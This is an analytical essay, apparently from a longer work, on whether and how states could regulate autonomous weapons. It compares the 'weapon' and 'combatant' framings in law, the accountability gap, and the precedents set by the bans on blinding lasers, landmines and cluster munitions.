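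Suppose a treaty allowed civilian drones but banned armed ones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian factories, where they would learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, which buildings to bomb, and perhaps how a successful company makes its batteries. A treaty on autonomy would be harder still, since it would have to distinguish between armed drones that differ only in their software. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI in general to face "insurmountable challenges" of this kind.

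Changes in military practice can move a technology out of the dead zone or keep it out, as happened with rockets. In 1964 an attempt to freeze the number of missiles failed, partly because the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from similar pads. By the 1970s its missiles were in silos, its space rockets were larger, and the United States no longer demanded inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this change mainly to the separation of missiles from space rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites. Which explanation is right matters for autonomy, because better satellites will not reveal what software a drone is running. Armies could instead confine autonomous functions to distinctive aircraft or bases, but few would want to give up the option of adding them elsewhere.

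The dead zone theory is not conclusive about the Geneva talks. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons or improve their performance, and autonomy is arguably one of these. Their evidence is about drones, and they extend it to AI by analogy. They also count the biological weapons treaty as support for the theory because the treaty's verification was so weak. By that standard, an autonomous weapons treaty without inspections would support the theory too, so few results could refute it.

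More importantly, a treaty can restrict how armies use a weapon without limiting how many they own. Vaynman and Volpe themselves recommend managing behaviour where states cannot monitor capabilities, although other states can then respond only after the damage is done. For autonomous weapons, this would work for only some rules. Investigators can often establish whether a drone hit a tank or a hotel and whether civilians were nearby, but they cannot tell from a crater how long the drone had been flying or whether anybody approved the strike. The Red Cross's proposed limits on targets and places would therefore be easier to check than its limits on time, and a general duty of human control would be hardest to check.

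### Who has to consent

Even a useful and verifiable rule can fail if every government has to accept it. This view therefore predicts that nearly the same text will pass easily in the General Assembly, where states vote, but stall or lose its force in the CCW in Geneva, which works by consensus. Events in 2026 broadly fit that prediction.

It is less obvious why powerful states take part in such talks at all. Mantilla (2023) argues in *Deflective Cooperation* that states create weak, face-saving institutions when social pressure to act clashes with lasting disagreement about whether to act. In the 1970s, according to Mantilla, Western governments were a minority in forums open to all states and faced certain defeat if disputes about the laws of war came to a public vote. His example of a face-saving institution is the CCW. The superpowers worked on it for over ten years without openly sabotaging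 it, and they moved the result closer to what they wanted.

On this view, negotiations on autonomous weapons will probably produce a modest agreement that lets everyone claim progress. But that outcome depends partly on social pressure, because governments that felt none would not need to save face. A campaign's language may therefore help produce an agreement even when it cannot make that agreement strong.

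### How Britain gave up cluster munitions

Constructivists, who hold that a state's interests depend partly on ideas it shares with others, think it is a mistake to set interests against wording. To work out its interests, a defence ministry has to decide what its weapons are for, which risks matter and what kind of country it serves, and other people can influence those decisions. In *Stepping back from the brink*, for example, Sauer accepts that autonomy has military value but argues that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. If both sides in a crisis have weapons that react within seconds, each may feel pressure to strike first. A general who comes to accept this argument still cares about the national interest as much as before, but has changed his view of what it is.

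The political scientist Margarita Petrova examined such a change in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016), which traces how Britain went from opposing a full ban on cluster munitions to supporting one. Britain had used these weapons in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, and argued that existing law was enough to govern them. In February 2007 it joined the talks that Norway had started outside the CCW to prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians.

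In March 2007 the British government withdrew what it called "dumb" cluster munitions but kept others, including an artillery shell whose bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode on impact. In drawing this distinction, the government implied that the weapons it kept did not leave dangerous duds behind. Researchers then examined bomblets of that type in Lebanon, where Israel had used them in 2006, and found that roughly one in ten had failed, which made the "smart" weapon hard to defend by the government's own standard. Retired British generals publicly called for a ban, and in May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

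Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* explains entrapment as exploiting the tension between what a government says and what it does. Petrova pairs entrapment with enticement, which works by offering a government praise and a chance to lead. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) applies the idea more widely and observes that the norms against mines and cluster munitions spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed the treaties.

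The British case is good evidence that words can commit a government to more than it intended, but weaker evidence that words alone changed its mind. The weapon's failure rate in Lebanon would have been embarrassing under any description. Brown had also replaced Tony Blair in 2007, and according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, uncertainty from political changes such as new leaders can make arms control possible. The change of forum also altered Britain's interests before anyone had persuaded it of anything. Britain could have vetoed the treaty in the CCW but not in Dublin, so it had to choose between joining a ban and watching others adopt one.

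### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If interests determine governments' positions, states that acquire autonomous drones should become less supportive of a treaty, and those that fall behind should become more supportive, whatever campaigners call the weapons. If wording has an independent effect, some governments should change position after accepting a new description, even though their weapons, enemies and military advice stay the same. Documents from the time would help to show whether a defence ministry had changed its assessment or been overruled.

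The American move on landmines comes close to the second pattern. In 2014 the Obama administration announced it would adopt almost all of the global ban despite longstanding military opposition, and Bower attributes this to years of argument in which campaigners and politicians used officials' own claims against them. Coe and Vaynman supply another example, perhaps unintentionally. Soviet leaders dropped their objection to missile inspections partly because the inspection plan had become less intrusive, but also because they had changed their minds about what they stood to lose. They had concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than secrets that mattered in war.

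Claims of military necessity can persuade in the same way. *Withdrawal symptoms*, a blog post critical of recent departures from the mine ban, says that Finnish politicians decided to leave against the advice of their defence forces, after hearing claims about how useful mines had been in Ukraine. If that is right, politicians' beliefs about the weapon counted for more than the military's assessment. But Russia's invasion had also changed Finland's sense of danger, so its interests had changed too.

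On autonomous weapons, Britain fits the interests view better. It dropped its demanding definition in 2022, but its ministers still opposed a treaty in 2024. The American refusal to accept the words "human control" in March 2026 is harder to classify. Governments fight over words in a draft because the words may become duties, and both views predict this equally well. It would be more telling if a delegation fought just as hard over how to describe the machine in a text that could never become binding.

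## Whether the law gives different answers for a weapon and a combatant

A delegation would have good reason to fight over how a text describes the machine if the description changed what the law required. Charli Carpenter argued that it would in *Robot Soldiers v. Autonomous Weapons*, an October 2008 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, published four years before Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*. The lawyer Kenneth Anderson had asked whether a battlefield robot should make decisions as an ideal soldier would, and Carpenter thought the comparison could affect whether anyone managed to stop such machines.

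In Carpenter's account, a new weapon fails its legal review if by its nature it cannot discriminate between civilians and combatants, or if nobody can control its effects after an army deploys it. The burden of proof falls on the designers. Soldiers must try to tell civilians from combatants but need not always succeed, and armies may use them even though commanders cannot fully control them in the field. If people came to see robots as soldiers, designers would probably have to show only that their machines were likely to do better than humans. On this reasoning, calling the machines "robot soldiers" holds them to a lower standard than calling them "weapons", so their opponents should avoid the term, though Human Rights Watch later used it.

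### Crootof's opposite result

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar at Yale, compared the labels "weapon" and "combatant" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018) and found that the law sets a lower standard for a weapon.

The law of weapons governs design. An autonomous weapon is lawful in itself if it does not cause unnecessary suffering, can be used in a way that spares civilians, is not expected to cause widespread and severe environmental damage, and does not rely on prohibited means such as poison. Crootof thinks the systems now in service meet these conditions, partly because armies use them in predictable surroundings or keep a person involved in each attack.

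The law of combatants governs conduct. Soldiers can obey or break the law, so states train them and threaten to punish them. The training assumes that a recruit arrives with common sense and a basic morality, whereas a machine has only its data and code. Crootof wrote that most people agreed autonomous weapons could not yet distinguish combatants from civilians, a distinction that even well-trained soldiers find difficult. The machines would therefore fail if judged as combatants, so the choice of label largely determines the legal answer.

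Carpenter and Crootof describe the same two bodies of law but apply them differently. Carpenter was thinking of wars in which fighters mix with civilians, and she treated the loss of control after launch as a reason to object to the machine. Crootof asks whether an army could use the weapon lawfully in at least one setting. Crootof's reading seems closer to the established rule. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta 2024) cites the military lawyer William Boothby for the view that a weapon that cannot tell civilian objects from military ones is not indiscriminate by nature, provided its intended use is limited to places and times without civilians.

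On combatants, Carpenter asks how well a soldier has to perform, while Crootof asks what someone must be capable of before an army may treat him as a soldier. An army can accept a recruit who will sometimes misjudge a situation, but not one who doesn't know what a civilian is. Carpenter was also considering the future machines that some roboticists promised, while Crootof was judging machines that existed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested in 2012 that robots might be able to comply with the rule of distinction in as little as ten years. If robots eventually can, Crootof's test will give the same result as Carpenter's.

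Calling a machine a soldier does not change its legal category. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) quotes the jurist Marco Sassòli, who says that weapons and human beings are "not situated on a sliding scale" because only humans have legal obligations. This distinction is the legal basis for the Geneva principle against anthropomorphism. Under current law, then, calling a machine a "combatant" is a way of arguing about it that invites listeners to apply a soldier's test to a weapon.

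Even so, Crootof is right that the law of weapons leaves questions open. Reviewers have no precedent for a weapon that keeps learning in the field and may become very different from the one they approved. They could require short deployments, regular resets or a ban on learning during missions, but states would probably need new guidelines for any of these, and calling the machine a combatant would not provide them.

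### A farmer with a hoe

Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a farming district to attack people carrying rifles. At dusk, a farmer walks home with a hoe on his shoulder. The drone's software misidentifies the hoe as a rifle, and the drone kills him.

If the drone is a weapon, lawyers will look at its design and then at the officer who launched it. One mistake does not make the design unlawful, since an army could lawfully use the same drone over trenches in an area that civilians left months ago. The officer had to do everything feasible to verify that the targets were military and to choose means that would limit harm to civilians. If the test reports warned that the software confused long-handled tools with rifles, sending it over farmland was reckless. If the reports gave no such warning and she had no other reason to expect the error, the death will probably count as an accident.

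If the drone is a combatant, the inquiry moves to the moment of firing. Investigators would ask a soldier what he saw, whether he really thought it was a rifle, and whether he could have waited for the man to come closer. An honest mistake would not make him a war criminal. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Heller's similar example of a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". But the drone had no beliefs, so investigators could not examine whether its mistake was honest.

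| | Drone as weapon | Drone as combatant |
|---|---|---|
| May the army use it at all? | Yes, if it has some lawful use | For Carpenter, if it is likely to do better than soldiers; for Crootof, not yet |
| What do investigators examine? | The tests, the launch order and the precautions | What the shooter saw and believed |
| Who could be guilty of a war crime? | A user who intended the harm or, on some readings, ignored a known risk | A shooter with a guilty mind, which a drone cannot have |

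Carpenter's comparison with soldiers would be hard to carry out. Bo points out that statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking, and that an accuracy rate from one sample of data may not hold in new circumstances. Even if reliable figures showed that soldiers at dusk mistake one hoe in fifty for a rifle and the drone one in a hundred, they would measure only object recognition, which is just part of the task. A soldier might also notice that the man is strolling towards a lit farmhouse and making no effort to hide, and the drone's error rate on pictures of hoes would not show whether its software could do the same.

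Calling the drone a combatant rather than a weapon changes whether the army may use it and what investigators should examine. But under either label, probably nobody goes to prison for an honest mistake.

### Children and animals

Crootof also considers child soldiers and animals used in war, which resemble autonomous weapons more closely. Both can act independently and unpredictably, and neither fits the ordinary law of war crimes, because an animal cannot have a guilty mind and a young child arguably cannot.

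Using child soldiers is itself a war crime, so a commander who sends them into battle is guilty whatever they do, and Crootof sees no accountability gap. She rejects the analogy to autonomous weapons because states banned the use of child soldiers mainly to protect children, and a robot does not need protection from the horrors of war. The comparison still shows that lawmakers can avoid the problem of an unpredictable fighter by making deployment the offence. For autonomous weapons, this would require a ban, which Crootof thinks is unlikely.

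Crootof finds animals the best analogy in many ways. In the Second World War the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but used its own diesel tanks for the training. On the battlefield the dogs followed the familiar smell under Soviet tanks. An engineer would recognise this as a training data problem. But there is almost no law on animal combatants to borrow. The only reference to animals in combat that she found in a humanitarian law treaty is in the CCW's protocol on mines, which prohibits attaching booby traps to animals or their carcasses.

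All four analogies also suggest that an autonomous weapon has a single body. Crootof expects some to be networks of sensors and drones, teams of people and machines, or malware with no body. She wants states to write supplementary law for autonomous weapons. In a summary for Just Security, *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, she proposes a "Convention on Certain Unconventional Warfighters", which states would negotiate outside the CCW because she considers it misleading to discuss these systems alongside traditional weapons.

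### Both sides switch labels

Crootof found that supporters and opponents of a ban both switch labels partway through their arguments. Supporters treat the machine as a combatant when they argue that it cannot follow the rules of targeting, show mercy or answer for its crimes, but as a weapon when they argue that states can ban it as they banned blinding lasers. Opponents treat it as a weapon when they say a commander can use it lawfully, but as a combatant when they say it will behave better than soldiers because it never gets tired, angry or bored.

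Crootof admits to switching between the two labels herself, and in the Just Security summary she attributes it to the poor fit of both labels, not to bad faith. Switching is sometimes reasonable. Her example is a driverless truck, which a lawyer might treat as a vehicle when applying the speed limit but as a driver or an employee when deciding who pays after a crash.

Problems arise when a single argument treats a machine as both a weapon and a combatant. Moyes criticizes campaigners who expect a weapon to judge proportionality. The same criticism applies equally to opponents who say that a robot would obey the law better than a soldier, because they also give a weapon a legal duty. Both sides could instead argue about what a commander can expect from the machine, and both would then need evidence about particular machines in particular places.

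If people on both sides adopt whichever label helps their case at the moment, their positions probably shape their framing more than the framing shapes their positions, at least among specialists.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

The accountability gap has done more than any other legal argument to make the machine look like an agent. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* observed that international discussion of the hazards had focused mainly on this gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) set out the argument in his article *Killer Robots*, five years before the campaign adopted the name.

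Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. His argument about who should answer for this goes roughly as follows:

1. A means of war is ethical only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
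2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous system may make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. Parents, similarly, do not answer for what their grown children do.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because the machine's orders did not determine what it did.
4. The machine cannot, because holding it responsible means being able to punish it, and punishment requires real suffering.
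5. So using such a machine in war is unethical.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by saying that we treat our enemies "like vermin" if nobody has to accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. This is close to the dignity argument, but concerns who answers for a death afterwards, not who decided on it. He allows that in some accidents nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical.

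An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but he counts this as punishment only if we would feel we had wronged the robot on learning it was innocent. If we felt that way about robots, losing one in battle would trouble us as much as losing a soldier, and the army would lose its reason for building them.

The premise about the commander is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place, and that existing autonomous weapons are similar. The farmer's death resembles the artillery case, since the drone misclassified a shape and had no reasons of its own. Sparrow's argument applies in full only to machines that nobody had built when he wrote, but campaigners have since used it more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) analyses the obstacles to holding anyone responsible for the actions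 of fully autonomous weapons, and adds that even a successful case might not achieve the purposes of accountability.

The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that unpredictability does not remove moral responsibility. Leaders who deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, may do terrible things unpredictably are to blame when it does, and designers and manufacturers who knew share the blame. This seems right, since we would blame a man who let a savage dog loose in a playground even though he didn't choose which child it bit. But his fault lies in the risk he took, and it would be smaller if the risk were smaller. An officer who launches a drone that has passed thorough tests, over ground she has good reason to think empty, may have done nothing wrong, so Miller's principle does not seem to make her blameworthy if the drone kills a farmer there.

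### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Some lawyers have tried to use command responsibility, the rule that makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates, to identify a responsible person. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinate, known or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

According to Spadaro, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that a human's control over an autonomous weapon "resembles and replicates" a commander's control over soldiers, because a commander can withdraw the weapon, redirect it, or limit it to a certain area and time. Spadaro replies that commanders make such decisions about every weapon in their arsenal, and nobody calls their other weapons subordinates. Command responsibility also requires that the subordinate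 has committed a complete crime, including the guilty mind. Even if the weapon is treated as a subordinate, the rule fails because the weapon is not enough of an agent to be guilty.

Crootof considers changing the rule so that the person in charge is always liable. She objects that this would punish people for negligence or bad luck, when criminal law should punish only the guilty. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders must punish crimes they could not prevent, but they can neither prevent a machine from doing harm nor punish it.

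Roff and Moyes, whose 2016 briefing includes accountability among the elements of human control, diagnose the problem differently. They trace many of the puzzles about accountability to a "blurring", in which people first treat autonomous weapons as tools and then as moral or legal agents. Sparrow seems to do this when he treats the machine as enough of an agent to relieve the commander of responsibility, but too much of a tool to bear any itself. If we treat the machine as a tool throughout, the officer used a weapon, and the ordinary rules on orders and on effective control over the people who operate it apply to her and her superiors.

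Sparrow anticipated something like this objection. He argues that there is a real category between tool and full agent, and that child soldiers already belong to it because they make their own choices but are too young to be held responsible for them. He thinks people usually deny this category by stipulating that everything in it is either a tool or a full agent, and that the case of children shows why this is unconvincing. If he is right, a machine with its own aims would not be a tool merely because lawyers had agreed to call it one. Roff and Moyes have the stronger argument about weapons such as Harpy, which have no such aims.

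Their diagnosis does not resolve the farmer's case. Crootof cites it with approval but still finds the gap under both labels. Even if the drone is called a tool throughout, an officer who neither intended nor foresaw the death is not guilty of a war crime. The gap remains because criminal law requires a guilty mind, and it also appears when a cruise missile malfunctions. Roff and Moyes seem aware of this, because they suggest that, if the existing rules are not enough, states could refine commanders' duties using ideas such as recklessness, dereliction of duty and strict liability, which does not depend on fault.

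### Mistakes by people and machines together

Heller thinks the gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger than it already is with human soldiers. He argues that the objection is much weaker if machines misidentify fewer targets. Bo agrees that a gap already exists but rejects the idea that machines are acceptable as long as they don't widen it. She borrows an account of how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The officer who prepared the target blames the commander for wanting a low casualty estimate, the commander trusted the estimate, and both blame the intelligence. When software is used, those involved also include the people who labelled the training images, chose the model and tested it.

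On this view, several errors caused the farmer's death. Perhaps someone collected too few pictures of farm tools, a tester worked only in daylight, and an officer did not ask about either. Each may have been careless without being criminal. Bo expects future prosecutions to depend on failures to supervise and on which risks people could foresee, but when she wrote in 2025, no one had been prosecuted for a war crime involving autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. Studies of some aviation accidents found that pilots kept getting the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Calling the machine a tool may encourage this by directing attention to whoever was nearest the controls. Calling it an agent may instead make the operator seem less involved. Spadaro mentions a study in which Dutch defence ministry staff attributed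 more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone.

### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restates the principle that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve AI. Gaeta thinks a strike that no human intended can unquestionably count as an act of the state, because the user always carries out the attack, even when the weapon hits something the user did not intend. Some scholars have wondered whether such strikes can count. If they did not, Gaeta warns, it might become impossible to establish that a state had broken the law when it used these weapons. *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* treats state responsibility as a complement to individual liability, since both can apply to the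 same attack.

Gaeta's argument establishes that the army killed the farmer, but not that it broke the law by doing so. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* attributes the remaining difficulty to humanitarian law itself, which was already unclear about the consequences of mistakes before AI. If a reasonable mistake does not violate the rule of distinction, the state has committed no wrong and owes the farmer's family nothing, whether a drone or a conscript fired the shot. The United States' 2020 commentaries show that it does not regard an accident or malfunction as a violation in itself.

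Crootof proposes making states strictly liable for the harm their autonomous weapons cause. The farmer's family could then claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, and the army would have a financial reason to test its software on pictures of hoes. Strict liability would not provide the responsible individual Sparrow asks for. States would have to agree to the change, and at present they can choose whether to pay the families of civilians they kill by accident.

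## What the bans on landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions show

States can ban a weapon without first agreeing who would be responsible for the deaths it causes. They did so with blinding lasers in 1995, anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and people who want a treaty on autonomous weapons often treat those bans as models. Campaigners for the earlier bans talked mostly about injured people. Some of their phrases made the weapon sound as if it acted on its own, but their case never depended on the weapon making a decision.

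### Lasers and the fear of blindness

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Diplomats then classed lasers as "future weapons" and gave them little attention. Sweden and Switzerland tried again at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few interested states opposed their effort, while most governments did not know anyone was developing such weapons and thought they were science fiction.

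The ICRC, where Doswald-Beck worked as a lawyer, then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. Because lasers are precise, nobody could call them indiscriminate, so the case for a ban had to rest on the suffering of soldiers. But many officials doubted that the law limited what an army could do to enemy soldiers during the fighting.

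In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Although the weapon was unfamiliar, Rosert and Sauer think the familiar injury helped the campaign, because people can imagine losing their sight. Associations of blind people and of veterans joined the call for a ban. The campaign could also point to at least one victim. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, described an American soldier in the Gulf War who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker through his rangefinder and instantly went blind.

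The brochure did not persuade the United States, which in January 1995 was still the only delegation that opposed having a protocol. According to Human Rights Watch, American military lawyers considered it legal to blind soldiers intentionally. That spring the Chinese company Norinco used a leaflet at an arms fair to advertise a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the American army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the ban, because officials could no longer assume that such weapons were far off. Campaigners had been describing the same injury for years, so the change in 1995 owed at least as much to evidence that the weapons were real as to those descriptions.

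The United States reversed its position on 1 September 1995, after a critical report by Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress. The argument about cruelty may have persuaded the Pentagon, but a cheap Chinese laser also gave it a selfish reason to want a ban. The Pentagon also gave up little, because it kept the lasers it used to measure distances and guide weapons, and Human Rights Watch reported that month that no country was believed to have fielded blinding lasers in significant numbers.

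The ICRC had wanted states to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but several governments would accept only a ban on a type of weapon. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) therefore prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, in wording that largely follows the new American policy. For all other lasers, states must take "all feasible precautions" against blinding anyone, including training their forces. Britain and the United States insisted on placing this duty on states because they feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge. The German delegation replied that the people to worry about were the potential victims. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, and the conference left the production ban out.

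The protocol on blinding lasers treats the laser purely as an instrument, and it covers both what a laser is designed to do and how armies use it. This is a small version of the two-tier approach that the ICRC now proposes for autonomous weapons.

### Landmines and what sets them off

Campaigners against landmines had the opposite problem, because everyone knew what a mine was and hardly anyone objected to it. People had called mines barbarous and cowardly in the nineteenth century but gradually came to accept them. Armies considered them lawful, defensive and indispensable.

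The ICRC and human rights groups published field hospital data that showed for the first time how many people landmines were injuring and in how many countries. Photographs showed individual victims. Campaigners added up the costs of clearing fields, leaving farmland idle and caring for amputees, while other studies questioned whether mines had much effect on the outcome of wars. According to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners also presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary", so the message was effective partly for reasons other than its accuracy.

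Some of this language did make the mine sound like an actor. In their article on human dignity, Rosert and Sauer quote the description of mines as weapons that "cannot distinguish between a soldier and an innocent civilian". This means only that a mine goes off under whoever steps on it, but when campaigners later said the same about robots, the phrase suggested a soldier who judges badly. Campaigners also compared mines with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, arguing that all of them kill indiscriminately and tend to escape their users' control.

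Engineers had partly addressed the problem with "smart" mines, which destroy or disable themselves after a set time. When the parties to the CCW revised their protocol on mines in May 1996, they distinguished between smart and "dumb" mines instead of banning both. More than forty states already wanted a complete ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998), but they could not get one by consensus. Canada invited supporters to Ottawa, and fifty states took full part in the first conference there. The process produced a treaty after fourteen months. In the negotiations, states could decide by a two-thirds majority, and only those that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights.

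The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will injure or kill. The 1996 CCW definition used the words "primarily designed". The ICRC had opposed "primarily" because a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other main purpose, and the Ottawa negotiators left the word out. They also made no exception for smart mines, which destroy themselves. These mines may spare civilians who cross the field later, but they are as deadly as other mines while they are active.

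The Ottawa treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what triggers it. A charge that a soldier detonates when an enemy patrol passes is not an anti-personnel mine under the treaty, because a person decides to set it off. The negotiators thus banned one weapon that fires without a human decision at that moment, and they could do so without discussing autonomy. The precedent is narrow, however, because the treaty does not ban mines set off by vehicles, which also fire without a human decision.

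### Cluster munitions that look for their own targets

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and kill people later, which is why campaigners could compare them with landmines. The ICRC's booklet *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) contains the treaty and a foreword by the organisation's president, who complains of the weapons' "unreliability and inaccuracy" and refers to weapons that "don't stop killing". The verb in the second phrase is agent language, but no reader would take it to mean that an unexploded submunition has intentions. The preamble mentions children, returning refugees and reconstruction, and the treaty's definition of victims includes the families and communities of the dead and injured.

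Article 2 exempts some munitions that would otherwise fall under the ban. To qualify, a munition must have all of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object";
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

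Under the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, a submunition's ability to find its own target helps exempt the weapon from the ban. The treaty describes this ability in almost the same words that the Geneva rolling text uses to characterise an autonomous weapon, as something that can "identify, select, and engage a target". For example, a shell that releases two five-kilogram submunitions is not a cluster munition if each one scans the ground for a tank and can destroy and deactivate itself. The same shell is a cluster munition if the submunitions simply fall and explode wherever they land.

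A government that wants autonomous weapons can reasonably cite this exemption, since more than a hundred states took part in the conference that adopted it and its stated purposes include avoiding "indiscriminate area effects". But target-finding alone does not qualify a weapon for the exemption. A shell with twelve target-finding submunitions is still illegal for parties to the treaty, however well each one recognises a tank. The negotiators may have had good reason to require several safeguards, because the self-destroying bomblets that Britain had defended failed far too often in Lebanon.

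The exemption is also weak evidence of what states thought about autonomy. They wanted to prevent wide-area attacks and unexploded submunitions, and nobody had yet organised a campaign about machines that select targets. A submunition that searches for a tank as it falls would probably satisfy most of the limits on time, area and targets that the ICRC now proposes, but a drone that searches a province for hours might not, even though the same phrase describes both.

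### How much the description explains

Governments, campaigners and armies faced very different circumstances in these cases:

| Weapon | Main frame | Visible harm | Military value | Forum | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | A cruel, permanent injury to soldiers | Few victims, but a familiar injury | Unproven; hardly any in service | CCW, by consensus | The United States and China took part and accepted the ban |
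| Landmines | Maimed civilians; loss of control | Very many victims, with hospital data and photographs | Long considered essential, later disputed | Outside the CCW, with majority votes | China, India and Russia stayed out of the negotiations; the United States tried to weaken the treaty |
| Cluster munitions | "De facto landmines" | Civilian casualties during and after attacks | Several armies valued them | Outside the CCW, with majority votes | The United States, Russia and China opposed the treaty |
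| Autonomous weapons | Machines that decide to kill; later, loss of human control | No characteristic injury and few known cases | Potentially high | CCW, by consensus | They take part; the United States and Russia oppose binding rules |

Landmines and cluster munitions have similar entries in almost every column, and the cluster munitions campaign deliberately borrowed from the landmine campaign, so they hardly count as two independent successes. Opponents of blinding lasers also talked about an injury, but the laser case differs from the other two in nearly every other way. Describing harm to people therefore worked in two very different settings, which is the best evidence in the table for that approach.

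Describing the harm a weapon does has not always led to a full ban. Opponents of incendiary weapons could show burnt children, yet armies may still use those weapons against enemy troops. The 1995 conference in Vienna had two main tasks, to strengthen the rules on mines and to consider a protocol on blinding lasers, and according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI it completed only the second. The same governments discussed both in the same weeks under the same consensus rule, and mines had far more victims and a much larger campaign against them. But mines were also in wide use, whereas hardly any army had blinding lasers to give up. This suggests that when every government has to agree, a weapon's value to armies can matter more than the harm it does or how well campaigners describe that harm.

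Campaigners also cannot choose a frame freely. The campaign against autonomous weapons began without victims, so it could hardly have copied the landmine campaign's message about injuries. The table has no case where people described a weapon as an agent while the other conditions favoured a ban, so we cannot tell from these treaties whether agent language would have failed in Ottawa or whether a message about injuries would have done better in Geneva.

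### Rosert and Sauer's recommendations

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They found that all three won allies in similar ways, by raising awareness, supplying expertise and building coalitions, but differed in their message and where they negotiated. "Blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians" are easy to understand, and campaigners tried to match that simplicity with the phrase "killer robots". Influential governments led the earlier bans (Sweden and France on lasers, Canada on landmines, Norway on cluster munitions), but in 2020 no government had taken that role on autonomous weapons.

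They drew three recommendations from this:

1. Campaigners should base their case on human dignity and put less weight on the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate.
2. They should ask states to make meaningful human control a legal duty, instead of asking them to ban a category of weapon.
3. They should stay in the CCW and challenge its custom of consensus, instead of taking the talks elsewhere.

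The laser ban gives some support to the recommendation on dignity, because it too protected soldiers and the case for it did not depend on the weapon missing its target. But the ICRC needed years of medical evidence to persuade officials who saw no reason to limit harm to combatants. It could also point to blindness, an injury those officials dreaded, whereas an offence against dignity leaves no such injury for doctors to describe.

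A legal duty of control seems the most useful of the three ideas, because autonomous weapons are hard to define as a category. It has a precedent in the requirement to take precautions when using ordinary lasers. Such a duty can weaken during negotiations, as happened with lasers. The Chairman's draft would have prohibited using laser beams to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected, and the duty that states finally accepted requires only "feasible" precautions.

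The advice to stay in the CCW rested partly on numbers that have since changed. Rosert and Sauer thought that a new norm needed the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones, and in 2020 only thirty supported a ban. Many more now want a binding instrument. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to ask the CCW parties to finish their work with a view to future negotiations (International Human Rights Clinic, *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, 2026). However, a government can easily vote for such a resolution, and doing so does not commit it to joining a treaty that the main military powers reject. Early support is also a poor guide to whether a ban will follow. Only 25 states had backed a Swedish declaration on cluster munitions shortly before Norway began the talks that produced the ban.

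### States that have left the treaties

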